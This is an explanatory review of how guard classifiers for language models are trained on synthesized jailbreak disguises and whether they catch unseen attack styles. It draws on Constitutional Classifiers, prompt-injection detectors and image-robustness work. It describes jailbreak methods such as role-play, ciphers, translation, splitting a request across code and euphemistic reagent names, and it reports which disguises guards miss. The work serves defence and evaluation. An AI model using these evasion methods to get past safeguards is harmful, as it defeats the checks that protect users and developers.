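# Do guard classifiers trained on synthesized attack disguises catch disguises they have never seen?

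## How guard classifiers are trained on synthesized attacks

A guard classifier, or guard, is a separate model that screens the text entering and leaving a language model, called the guarded model. It labels a prompt, a response or a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, and the system blocks anything labelled harmful. Developers also train guarded models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get round that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or frame a request so that the model answers anyway. A guard adds a second defence, and its operator can retrain it without changing the guarded model.

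A guard needs examples of disguised requests to learn to recognise them, and many developers now generate these examples. They take a plain harmful request, have another language model paraphrase it, translate it, encipher it or put it in a story, and train the guard on the results. A training set can contain only some of the unlimited number of possible disguises. Whether the guard also catches the others depends on what it learned from the disguises in its training set, and therefore on how those examples were made.

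### Inputs, outputs and exchanges

An input classifier scores only the user's prompt, before the guarded model answers, while an output classifier scores only the answer. Chat systems display answers as the model produces them, so an output classifier has to score the text continuously, and the system cuts the answer off once the score gets too high. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one of each for *Constitutional Classifiers* at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They meant the output classifier to stop harmful answers and the input classifier to stop prompts that try to get around the output classifier.

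Neither of these two classifiers scores a prompt and its answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to exploit this. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question across several functions in code and tell the model to reassemble and answer it, so that no single fragment looks suspicious. An attacker can also have the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looks like cookery to anyone who has not seen the prompt. An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the prompt, and it let through fewer serious attacks per attempt than the two separate classifiers when people tried to break both systems. Cunningham and colleagues found that it needed no new training method, because their ordinary input classifier already worked well when they gave it whole exchanges.

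The same team also uses a probe, a small linear classifier that takes as input the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no compute. In the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger exchange classifier.

### Why developers manufacture attacks

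Real attacks are scarce in the form that a particular guard needs. In *GRAID*, Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) at the bank Capital One write that commercial guards often have to catch attacks specific to one business, which public datasets lack and which may look harmless out of context. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, by Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) at Apple, gives privacy as another reason for the scarcity.

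Synthesizing attacks also makes retraining faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard that the security company Sangfor sells. When a new kind of jailbreak got past it, Sangfor's staff used to collect and label examples by hand and retrain, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Now they supply a description and at least 30 examples, and a group of language models turns these into about 4,000 labelled training examples. The whole cycle takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. More broadly, *BARRED* (2026), a paper on guards for custom policies, describes a mixture of human-labelled and synthetic data as typical for guard models.

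### The Constitutional Classifiers pipeline

Sharma and colleagues published one of the fuller accounts of such a pipeline, though they left out some details for security. The pipeline starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the guard should block and what it should allow. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, explains that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. In the paper's example constitution, which concerns chemical weapons, the harmful category covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless category covers school chemistry, cleaning products and the chemistry of baking. It also includes counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals, because this guard is meant to block only help with chemical weapons.

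Next, a language model writes queries across all the categories of the constitution, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model for this, which has been trained to be useful but not to refuse. Even so, it sometimes refuses, and a refusal labeled as a harmful answer would teach the guard to treat refusals as harmful, so another model looks for refusals and removes them.

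The next stage, augmentation, adds disguised copies of the examples to the training set. Sharma and colleagues translate queries and answers into other languages, have a language model paraphrase them, vary the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and insert requests into known jailbreak formats. They also combine these transformations, so one example may be both translated and framed as a role-play.

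Another kind of attack comes from automated red teaming, in which a language model attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The model receives a forbidden query and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlines a conversation that might extract the answer, and then writes out the conversation, sometimes over many turns. The team balances these attacks with a similar number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as what sarin gas is. The attacks and innocent questions together generally make up less than 2% of the training data.

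The prototype that Anthropic opened to human attackers had that last ingredient, but the later chemical-weapons guards, on which the team ran its automated tests, did not. The team left it out because the innocent questions had turned out to be too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels noisy. Any ability the later guards have to recognize disguises therefore comes from augmentation and from the language model that the team started with.

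Finally, the team mixes in a pool of ordinary harmless text, which it collected from contractors and not from customers' conversations, and fine-tunes a language model on everything. The input classifier learns to complete a sentence with the verdict. The output classifier has to work on unfinished answers, so its training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(harmful | first T′ tokens)),

where the sum runs over every length T′ up to the full answer. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label y. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and λ sets how much it counts. Every opening stretch of an answer thus carries the label of the complete answer, even if the first few sentences are innocuous.

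### One request in four disguises

To illustrate the transformations with a harmless example, suppose a guard's constitution forbids help with baking, so "How do I bake bread?" is labeled "harmful".

| Transformation | The request afterwards | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | How do I bake bread? | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | What are the steps for making a loaf at home? | The wording |
| Role-play frame | You are an old baker in a novel. Teach your apprentice, step by step, how to bake bread. | The setting; the key words are still there |
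| Translation (French) | Comment faire du pain ? | The language |
| Caesar shift of three | Move each letter of the last two words back three places, then answer: how do I ednh euhdg? | The spelling of the key words |

A Caesar shift replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of three, "bake bread" becomes "ednh euhdg". A filter that searched for the word "bread" would catch the role-play and miss the other three.

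Augmentation gives all four new versions the label of the original. If x is a request, y its label and T a transformation, the training set gains the pair (T(x), y) alongside (x, y), and no one labels T(x) separately. This saves a lot of labelling, but the label is only correct if T(x) still asks for what x asked for. A careless paraphrase might come out as "What is bread made of?", which is a different and perhaps permitted question. The role-play might elicit a scene between baker and apprentice with no recipe in it. The quality of a translation depends on the translator's skill in the language. Sangfor's system failed twice on an attack in a less widely spoken language, which Ming and colleagues attribute to the weakness of their data-writing models in such languages. The cipher loses no information, but it is a request only to a reader who can decode it.

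Combining transformations makes a change in meaning more likely. If each transformation kept the meaning 95% of the time, and failures were independent, a chain of three would keep it about 86% of the time.

### Checking that the label still holds

Sharma and colleagues check whether a transformed prompt keeps its meaning by giving it to a helpful-only model and comparing the response with that model's answer to the plain question. They discard the prompt if the two do not overlap enough. They applied this check to their evaluation prompts and a similar one to the output of automated red teaming, after finding that many generated attacks drew out harmful content without answering the original question. Training on those attacks had made the guards worse. They advise confirming that generated attacks get harmful answers from a helpful-only model and that supposedly benign examples stay clear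 of the boundary. They state that the transformations used for ordinary augmentation preserve meaning, but the paper does not describe a test of this.

The method discards prompts whose meaning has changed. As a side effect, it also discards prompts that the helpful-only model cannot decipher, even if a person or a stronger model could.

Other developers use a model to check the label directly. In Kazemi Rad and colleagues' pipeline, one model rewrites a text and a second checks that the original label still applies. A separate measurement checks that the new text is not too similar to the old one. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guard for AI agents whose training examples come from 74 language models and cover 133 languages. After translation, a model labels each example again, and the pipeline discards any example whose label has changed.

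Ilin and colleagues treat all generated labels as weak evidence, and one of their experiments suggests why. They rewarded a text generator for producing examples that their classifier got wrong, hoping for subtle attacks. Instead, it wrote unsafe text when the prompt called for safe text, and vice versa. The classifier's answers were then counted as errors because the labels were wrong. After a second round of this training, the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of how much harm it catches and how often its alarms are right) fell from 0.57 to 0.47 on a public test of toxic prompts.

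Training sets need disguised harmless examples too, because if every role-play in the set were harmful, a guard could do well in training by flagging role-play regardless of content. Ming and colleagues therefore apply the same transformations to harmless requests as to harmful ones, and SingGuard-NSFA's generators produce each risky example together with a harmless one that resembles it on the surface.

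Anthropic made a deliberate exception for ciphers. Its input classifier has built-in instructions to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or other secret code, whatever the hidden content. Under that rule, the enciphered bread request counts as harmful even though the request itself is harmless.

### Measuring a guard

A guard produces a score, roughly the probability that the text is harmful, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful examples that the guard flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them. Anthropic's prototype was very cautious and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the company's chat service.

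Either the detection rate or the false positive rate can be misleading on its own. Before Sangfor retrained its guard on role-play, the guard detected 97.38% of harmful role-play requests but also flagged 66.87% of harmless ones. After retraining on both harmful and harmless role-play requests, it detected 97.70% of the harmful ones and flagged 1.71% of the harmless ones. Nearly all of the improvement was in false positives, so the detection rate alone would barely show it.

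For this reason researchers usually cap the false-positive rate and then compare detection. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They set looser limits for two other sets of harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the guard refused 0.1% of WildChat. Such a cap explains why adding synthetic *harmless* examples to the training data improved Anthropic's detection of attacks by over 40%. A guard that gives harmless chemistry questions high scores needs a high threshold to stay under the cap, and more attacks then score below that threshold.

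The cap holds only for the kind of text it was measured on. The chemical-weapons guards flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer from the whole guarded system. An attempt succeeds only if the guard misses it and the guarded model complies. The rate also depends on what counts as harmful. In Anthropic's automated tests, where the guards cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%, an answer counted only if it covered at least two relevant topics and at least a quarter of those that a helpful-only model typically covers.

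An attack success rate can therefore be lower than 100% minus the detection rate. Sharma and colleagues gave a helpful-only model, with no guard, a random sample of the prompts that human attackers had written against their prototype. Only about 16% produced a sufficiently detailed harmful answer, probably because the attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the guard. A low attack success rate may mean that the guard is good, or that the disguise changed the question too much to get a harmful answer.

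## What counts as an unseen attack style

Researchers often report that a guard generalizes to unseen attacks. "Unseen" can mean a new request, cipher, kind of framing or attacker, and a guard may handle one of these and fail on another. Several of the most careful tests come from work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. Prompt-injection detectors look for hostile instructions rather than harmful topics, but their developers must also decide what counts as new in a test.

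### Six kinds of novelty

The examples in the table again use the guard whose constitution forbids help with baking. The table lists the kinds of novelty roughly from mildest to strongest.

| What is new | In training | In the test | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A question about bread, in a Caesar shift of three | A question about cake, in the same shift | The guard can handle this cipher whatever the request |
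| Variant | A Caesar shift | Morse code | It can handle ciphers other than the one it trained on |
| Combination | Role-play and Caesar shifts, separately | A role-play with its key words in a Caesar shift | It still recognizes known disguises when they are stacked |
| Style | Ciphers and role-play | A question cut into pieces for the model to reassemble | Its training carries over to a disguise that works differently |
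| Data source | Prompts from one developer's pipeline | Prompts that another team collected | It does not depend on the habits of one pipeline |
| Attacker | A fixed set of prompts | A person who sees what the guard blocks and tries again | It holds up when someone searches for its weak points |

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that covers the milder kinds. It uses six jailbreak strategies, and no request appears in more than one of its training and test sets, so even the "in-distribution" test contains new requests. The "out-of-distribution" test also changes the strategy, but only to a related one. Morse code replaces Caesar shifts and ASCII codes, and a harmful request that was nested in a Python script or a LaTeX table is now nested in a paragraph to be completed. Another test takes a known strategy, leading the model towards a forbidden topic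 over several turns, and adds an encoding. These tests are useful, but none of them withholds a whole style.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) withheld whole attack styles from training. The training set had no encoded or reversed text, no instructions split across variables and no languages other than English. On a test set in which those styles made up about 60% of the attacks, the classifier was right 75.5% of the time. Labeling every prompt an attack would have scored 66.0%. The same classifier scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool that Akhi held out. In repeat runs on the withheld styles, it caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded ones.

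It therefore matters how different a style is from the known ones, as well as whether it is new. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) measured this for a monitor that tries to recognize when an attack comes from an unfamiliar method. For each of eleven withheld methods, the paper computed how poorly the method's prompts fit each known source and used the score for the best-fitting source as the method's distance. That distance correlated at 0.98 with how often the monitor recognized the method as new. The monitor detects novelty, not harm, so a guard might instead do best on attacks close to the ones it knows. Either way, an average over the eleven "unseen" methods combines results for methods that closely resemble known ones with results for methods that don't.

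A change of data source can hurt a detector's performance even when the attacks were in its training data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen released detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless text. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks in Liu's test. Liu also planted 62 attack instructions from a third collection in the product names of a simulated shop. PIGuard had trained on 53 of them as short standalone prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other nine, so training on the wording gave it no advantage in the new setting.

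A new attacker can adapt to the guard, which a fixed collection of prompts cannot do. In their human red teaming, Sharma and colleagues explained the system's architecture to participants, told them which of their submitted answers had counted as successes, and let them try again. The ladder is only roughly ordered, though, because a new attacker may begin with an old jailbreak, and a new dataset may contain only role-play.

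### New disguises and new harms

All of this concerns the form of an attack. Content can be new as well. Augmentation pairs each transformed request T(x) with the label y of the original, and that label comes from a policy P, which says what the guard should block:

y = P(x).

A new disguise changes the transformation T, while a new harm either changes the request x to a subject missing from the training data or changes the policy P. Augmentation varies T but keeps x and P fixed, so it can directly teach a guard only about the form of a request. For example, a guard trained to block questions about bread might recognize them in every cipher and still pass a question about brewing after its operator adds brewing to the forbidden list.

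Guards often fail in this second way. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained image guards under one of five policies and tested each guard under all five. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the guard trained on the policy at one extreme called every image safe and scored 0% on the other four. Reinforcement learning reduced the problem without removing it. For text guards, *UniGuard* (2026) added the written policies from one benchmark's training set to a small guard's training data. The guard's score on that benchmark rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two other benchmarks barely moved.

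Training on a wide range of policies seems to help more. *DynaGuard* (2025) did this and reports strong results on rules absent from its training data, although the policy data alone was not enough for the best scores on general safety tests. None of these results shows whether a guard can detect attacks in an unfamiliar disguise. How well a guard adapts to new policies may not predict how well it detects attacks hidden in ciphers.

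"Out-of-distribution" can refer to either kind of novelty, so the two are easy to confuse. For example, *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports strong out-of-distribution detection of jailbreaks that hide their purpose behind a framing, but only the attacker's goal is new in that test.

### How a held-out test leaks

A test leaks when something in training gives away part of the answer. With attack styles, this happens most obviously when a similar style is left in the training set. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, withheld one jailbreak type at a time and think that similar types left in training raised some of their scores. Drawing training and test prompts from the same source can have the same effect. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) took its 100 test jailbreaks from the same public collection as its training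 jailbreaks. In Akhi's random split, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt, which may help explain the perfect score.

The same request can also appear in both the training and test data. If training includes "How do I bake bread?" in plain English and the test includes it as a role-play, a guard can classify the role-play correctly just by recognizing the request. Peng and colleagues prevented this for exact copies by using different requests in training and testing. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) addresses near-copies by grouping prompts with a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.8 (the number of elements two texts share, divided by the number of distinct elements across both) and putting each whole group in either training or the test.

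Pretraining is harder to control because most guards start as language models trained on a large part of the internet, which contains many explanations of Caesar shifts and many role-plays. A style can therefore be absent from the guard's own training set but present in its pretraining data. Researchers who study whether models can combine known words in new ways have the same problem. They withhold certain words from training, but those words already appear in the pretraining data. When *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced them with words that pretraining had not covered, the pretrained models' scores dropped sharply, while models without pretraining did about as well as before.

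Measuring what augmentation teaches a guard requires a control, which is a second guard trained from the same base model without the augmented examples and given the same test. Only the first guard's improvement over the control can be attributed to augmentation. An operator who only wants attacks caught can skip this comparison, because it makes no difference to them where the guard's ability came from.

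Released guards raise a similar doubt, since they may have been trained on a style that the tester considers new. ProtectAI v2, a public detector, caught all 300 of the encoded attacks on which Akhi's own classifier did badly. Akhi suggests that ProtectAI v2's training data covered more attack types. Outsiders can seldom check this, and only two of the fifteen detectors in Liu's comparison had enough published training data for an audit.

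Choosing the threshold by looking at the test attacks also leaks information about them into the guard. Sharma and colleagues tuned their thresholds on their own set of jailbreak attempts. They chose only two numbers, one per classifier, which leaves much less room for overfitting than training on those attacks would, but an operator facing a new style cannot do the same. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) follows a stricter procedure, setting the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset and then keeping it fixed for every new kind of attack. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) also freezes the models, the prompts and the calibration before the final test.

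Finally, harmful and harmless examples often come from different places. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 17 datasets, of which six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A classifier can label prompts from these 11 datasets correctly by recognizing each dataset's formatting, without understanding the prompts. It can also learn to treat disguise itself as a sign of an attack. When Akhi added 24 encoded or split attacks to the training set, the classifier's detection of encoded attacks in unfamiliar formats rose from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the training set had no harmless prompts in such forms, and the share of harmless encoded prompts that the classifier allowed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. A test without harmless encoded prompts would have shown only the improvement in detection.

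### Leaving out a style or a dataset

Two designs block some of these leaks by repeating the test with something different withheld each time. In a leave-one-style-out test, researchers divide the attacks of each style s into a training part and a test part, A_s. They train one guard, f_all, on every style, and another, f_−s, on every style except s. The cost of never having seen style s is then

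gap(s) = detection(f_all, A_s) − detection(f_−s, A_s).

Both guards are tested on the same attacks, at thresholds with the same false-positive rate, so only their training differs. This is fairer than comparing one guard's scores on role-play and ciphers, because ciphers might be harder to detect even with training. The test is stricter when the held-out style s is defined more broadly. Holding out only Morse code while other ciphers stay in training tests detection of a new variant, whereas holding out all ciphers tests detection of a new style.

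In a leave-one-dataset-out test, what researchers withhold is a source. With datasets D_1 to D_K, they train a classifier f_−i on all of them except D_i and compute

score(i) = M(f_−i, D_i),

where M is any measure of performance, such as accuracy. Fomin brought this design to the detection of malicious prompts and found that ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, gave flattering results. If D_i contains only attacks, its score is a detection rate and has to be read beside the false positives on other datasets.

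Withholding a dataset and withholding an attack style cannot replace each other as tests. After one dataset is withheld, the others may still contain many role-play attacks, and removing role-play may still leave attacks that share the formatting of the dataset it came from. A strict test of a new style from a new source would remove every training example that shares either its style or its source with the test examples.

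Accuracy can also vary so much between withheld datasets that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test with probes on 29 datasets. The accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the withheld datasets, compared with about 0.01 when the datasets were mixed. It depended far more on which dataset was withheld than on the kind of probe.

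Both designs need a separate training run for each withheld style or dataset. Fomin's simple classifiers train in minutes, but fine-tuning a large language model dozens of times takes a lot of compute. That may be why developers of large guards tend to withhold one fixed set of styles and train only once.

### A worked example

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an operator sets a guard's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts, and the guard then catches 970 of 1,000 attacks in known styles and 850 of 1,000 in an unseen style. The detection rate is only 12 percentage points lower for the unseen style, but the guard misses five times as many attacks, 150 instead of 30. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker with ten tries would get at least one past the guard 26% of the time with known styles and 80% of the time with the unseen one.

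Both figures depend on the threshold. To see how, assume that the guard's scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmless prompts, known attacks and unseen attacks. Measured in standard deviations from the harmless average, a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold t at 2.33. The detection rate is Φ(μ − t), where μ is the average score of the attacks and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. Detection rates of 97% and 85% then imply averages of 4.21 for known attacks and 3.36 for unseen ones. With those values fixed, only t moves:

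| False-positive rate | Known styles caught | Unseen style caught | Gap | Misses, unseen against known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86.8% | 60.7% | 26 points | 3 times as many |
| 1% | 97.0% | 85.0% | 12 points | 5 times as many |
| 5% | 99.5% | 95.7% | 4 points | 8 times as many |

The guard is the same in every row. A looser threshold makes the gap look smaller but the ratio of misses look worse, so an author could choose whichever figure suits an argument. To catch 97% of the unseen attacks, this operator would have to accept false positives on about 7% of harmless prompts. Comparisons between guards with different thresholds have the same weakness. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) list undisclosed thresholds and thresholds tuned separately for each dataset among the common faults of published evaluations. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tunes its own detectors but leaves outside ones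 at their original settings, so it compares threshold-dependent scores only within each group.

Suppose the researchers had only 100 attacks of each kind, and the guard caught 97 of one and 85 of the other. The usual textbook interval for 97 out of 100 runs from 93.7% to 100.3%, but a catch rate can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns of this problem and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. In simulations with only 15 yes-or-no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval contained the true value about 96% of the time, compared with about 69% for the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data.

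The 95% Wilson intervals for the catch rate here are 91.5% to 99.0% for the known styles and 76.7% to 90.7% for the unseen one. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the miss rate for the unseen style could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 17 times the rate for the known styles. With 1,000 attacks of each kind, that range would be 3.4 to 7.3. Even these ranges assume that the prompts are independent, and a hundred prompts made by disguising the same ten questions provide less information than a hundred separate questions. Testing more prompts in one new cipher also reveals little about how well the guard would catch attacks in another. Measuring the false-positive rate takes a large sample too, because 1% of 100 harmless prompts is a single prompt.

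### Checking a held-out claim

- What exactly is new: the request, the variant, the combination, the style, the source or the attacker? Or is it the kind of harm?
- Which related styles stayed in training, and do any requests appear on both sides?
- How well does the same base model do without the augmented examples?
- On what data did the researchers set the threshold, and did they fix it before the test?
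- Does the test include harmless prompts in the same disguises and from the same sources?
- How many attacks does the guard miss at a stated false-positive rate, and how many does it miss when it has trained on the style?
- How many separate requests and styles lie behind the percentage?

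## A concept of harm, a list of disguises, or suspicion of any disguise

Suppose a developer trains the baking guard on role-plays, translations and Caesar shifts, and it labels nearly all of its training examples correctly. It could have learned any of three things. Under the harm hypothesis, the guard works out what a disguised request asks for and judges that, so a disguise helps an attacker only if the guard cannot read it. Under the list hypothesis, the guard has learned to handle role-plays, translations and Caesar shifts one at a time and has no method for other disguises. Under the suspicion hypothesis, the guard has learned that disguised requests are usually harmful, so it flags requests because they are disguised.

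A real guard probably combines all three, and the mixture may vary by style. It might detect harmful meaning in French, recognize role-plays by their stock opening lines and flag anything that looks enciphered. Separating the hypotheses is still useful because they call for different work. If the guard relies on a list of disguises, its operator has to keep adding to it. If it flags any disguise, the operator should worry less about missing new attacks than about flagging innocent people who write in unusual ways. If it has a concept of harm, the operator can concentrate on the policy and on the guard's ability to read disguised text.

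### Why a low training loss fits all three

Training with augmentation minimizes an average loss:

R_Q(f) = E_{(x, y) ~ D} E_{T ~ Q} [ ℓ(f(T(x)), y) ].

f is the guard, D is the source of labeled requests, and ℓ is a penalty for wrong verdicts, such as cross-entropy. Q specifies the training transformations and how often the developer draws each one. The inner average is over disguises of one request, and the outer average is over requests. Q includes leaving a request unchanged, so plain examples also enter the average.

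Only texts that Q can produce affect the training loss. Three guards could therefore behave identically on those texts, and have the same low loss, but differ on all other texts. The first calls every other text harmless, as the list hypothesis predicts. The second calls them all harmful, so it is suspicious of every unfamiliar disguise. The third judges them correctly, so it has a concept of harm. The training loss cannot show which of these guards the developer has.

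New requests are a milder problem than new disguises. The training set does not contain every question about bread either, but if the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, a guard that does well on a large random sample will probably do well on the rest. This reasoning does not apply to a disguise that an attacker has just invented, because it is not a random draw from Q.

For example, suppose a guard catches 99% of attacks in known disguises, and 5% of all attacks use a new one. Its overall detection rate would be about 94% if it missed every attack in the new disguise and about 99% if it caught them all. But attackers choose their disguises, and if they all switched to the new one, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

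Expecting augmentation to work on unseen disguises therefore requires a further assumption. It could be that the language model underneath the guard already understands the new disguise, that Q is so varied that a general rule is easier to learn than a list, or that the model is large enough to learn such a rule. Researchers in image recognition met the same problem several years earlier, and their results bear on all three assumptions.

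### Image classifiers and unfamiliar noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch on distorted photographs and tested them on other distortions. The networks sorted the photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Those trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion, but the skill did not always carry over to similar ones. To a person, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount. Yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored at about chance on uniform noise.

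Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. The team trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the eight they were trained on, but they were right only 11% to 14% of the time on the noise they had not seen. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, a gap of at least 56 percentage points in the terms of the leave-one-style-out test. People coped with uniform noise much better than networks trained on ordinary photographs, so the noisy pictures still held enough information.

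Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a much better result. Their objective has the same form as the one above, with random noise added to the picture in place of T. They tuned the strength of the noise, kept half of each training batch clean and started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. This method beat almost all earlier defenses on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions such as blur, snow and fog. Training against noise chosen to mislead the network also worked well on corruptions other than noise. Rusak and colleagues pointed out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise.

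The two results are easier to reconcile after Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They took nine basic image transformations and trained networks on every possible subset, 512 in all. For each subset they measured how close its most similar sample came to a given test corruption:

distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖φ(a) − φ(c)‖,

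where φ is the average change that a transformation causes in a network's internal features, and φ(c) is averaged over samples of the corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6. Augmentations that came closer to a corruption generally gave fewer errors on it. Some of the similarities were easy to overlook. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur, so networks trained on shifts improved on motion blur although no one had included it in training.

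Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from corruptions that were far from the old ones by a related measure. They made it as hard as the first benchmark for a network with ordinary training. Every published augmentation method they tried did worse on the second benchmark than on the first, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different architecture, did not show this pattern.

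| Training method | Error, old benchmark | Error, new benchmark | Gain over ordinary training, old | Gain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix (chains and blends of common transformations) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

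The gains in the last two columns are subtractions, and the bottom row is less comparable than the others because that network came already trained with different settings. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were equally good on the old benchmark, but on the new one Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its advantage and AugMix kept about 60%. Mintun and colleagues argue that a broad mixture is more likely to contain something similar to whatever comes next. This is close to the list hypothesis, except that each entry on the list also covers its near neighbors.

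They also suggest treating the augmentations as a small training set and the corruptions as the test set. By that count, many augmentation methods have only about ten training examples. Similarly, 4,000 attacks made with ten transformations give a guard many examples of requests but only ten of disguises.

The early failures showed that a gain from augmentation on one set of distortions could mostly disappear on another. They were no reason to abandon augmentation, which *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes as a dominant approach to handling image corruption.

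### Testing the premises

The image results may be a poor guide to guards because most guards start as language models. The networks of Geirhos and colleagues had no earlier training on other kinds of pictures, whereas a guard's base model has usually been trained on French, fiction and explanations of ciphers. A cipher also preserves the information in a message, unlike noise in an image. Both differences favor the guard, but it is at a disadvantage in facing attackers who search for its weaknesses, which image classifiers tested on snow and fog do not face.

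To see what pretraining could add, split the guard into two steps. A function φ turns the text into an internal representation, and a rule h turns the representation into a verdict. Suppose φ already places a request in a new disguise T′ close to the same request in plain form:

φ(T′(x)) ≈ φ(x).

Then h(φ(T′(x))) will usually equal h(φ(x)), unless the plain request was already near h's decision boundary. So h can correctly classify a request in a disguise it was never trained on, if the base model can read that disguise.

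This condition held for some disguises when Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two openly available guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe on each guard's activations to tell harmful plain prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to encoded versions of new prompts. For homoglyphs, which are letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets, the probe on Llama Guard 3 ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 85% of the time, compared with 94% for plain text. For genuine ciphers, they could not show that the probe was detecting content. The base model of Llama Guard 3 could not decode 12 of the 19 encodings, and WildGuard's could not decode 14.

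A guard can label a harmful prompt safe even when the probe detects the harmful content. When invisible characters separated the letters of a harmful prompt, the probe found harmful content in about 8 of 100 prompts that Llama Guard 3 labeled safe, and in about 7 of 100 for WildGuard. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the guards' verdicts depend on the information the probe detects, so this result does not explain why the guards passed those prompts.

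Sharma and colleagues built better guards from a model that had only been pretrained than from one that Anthropic had also trained to be harmless. They think the harmlessness training taught the model a conflicting idea of harm. For example, it may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, while the guard's policy covered only chemical weapons. A guard apparently benefits from its starting model's ability to read, but a concept of harm learned for another purpose can interfere.

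Variety in Q also has some support. Sharma and colleagues generally caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate when they trained on more kinds of transformation. However, a classifier would improve this way whether it had learned a general rule or just a longer list of disguises. Image researchers have studied this question more closely, and their results somewhat favor the list explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024), networks became stable mainly under the transformation they had trained on, with some spillover to related ones. Training on rotation also helped with mirror images, but not vice versa.

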